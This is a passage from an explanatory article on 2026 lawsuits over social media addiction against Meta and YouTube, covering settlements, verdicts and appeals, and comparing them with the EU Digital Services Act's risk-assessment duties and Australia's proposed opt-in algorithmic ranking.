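A third trial opened in August in a federal court in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. The trial might have produced a verdict on intention, but Meta settled on August 26, the day after Adam Mosseri began testifying and before Mark Zuckerberg took the stand. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives $17.1 billion and 29 states, the number that sued together in 2023, and reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

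In its settlement, Meta agreed to cap the time children spend on its apps each day, to send them no push notifications during school hours and to limit "like" counts. The settlement also led to the opt-out from Instagram's ranking that began for teenagers in December. The settlement amount is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. A settlement that large suggests that Meta feared the verdict, but Meta could have feared it without having done what the plaintiffs allege, because Meta said in its own filings that the penalties could be up to $1.4 trillion.

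The other judgments were still open to challenge in early December 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed, and YouTube followed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither appeal appears to have been decided. Meta has also said it will appeal the New Mexico order. The order's five-year term pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

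Nuisance claims have already failed elsewhere. In November, a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Claims about misleading statements have done better. In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found almost 44 million violations in what Facebook had told users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (about $570 per violation), according to New Mexico Political Report's *Courts & Justice*.

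### Duties that don't wait for intent

Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services pose to elections, fundamental rights and children's well-being, among other things. The Act covers risks that stem from a service's design and from how people use it, so a company must take reasonable measures even against problems its users started. These measures may include testing and changing its recommender.

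The Act also requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommenders use. The largest platforms must offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling the user, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fault matters again at the penalty stage. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. For Meta, 6% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion.

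This suits a harm with many causes better than a lawsuit does, because someone can be required to act before anyone works out how many of the thirty points are due to the ranking and how many to the users. Its weakness is that the company writes the first assessment and chooses what to compare its feed with. It also does little for the baker, who wants someone to answer for what happened to her shop rather than for a category of risk.

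Under Australia's simpler plan, the government would change the default. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as making ranking opt-in, so that feeds would run in time order until a user chose otherwise. Another of Hutchinson's reports that month described a weaker version, which would give users a right to set time order as their own default. The difference matters because most people stay with the default, as most participants did in the 2023 experiment on X.

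An opt-in rule would probably affect new users most. Someone who joined under the Australian rule would choose whom to follow before the ranking could influence the choice, whereas existing users would keep the accounts it had led them to follow. The rule would also be a fairer test of the companies' favourite argument, that people want the ranking. If most Australians went to the trouble of switching it on, as Magid did, platforms would have much better evidence for that claim than they have now.
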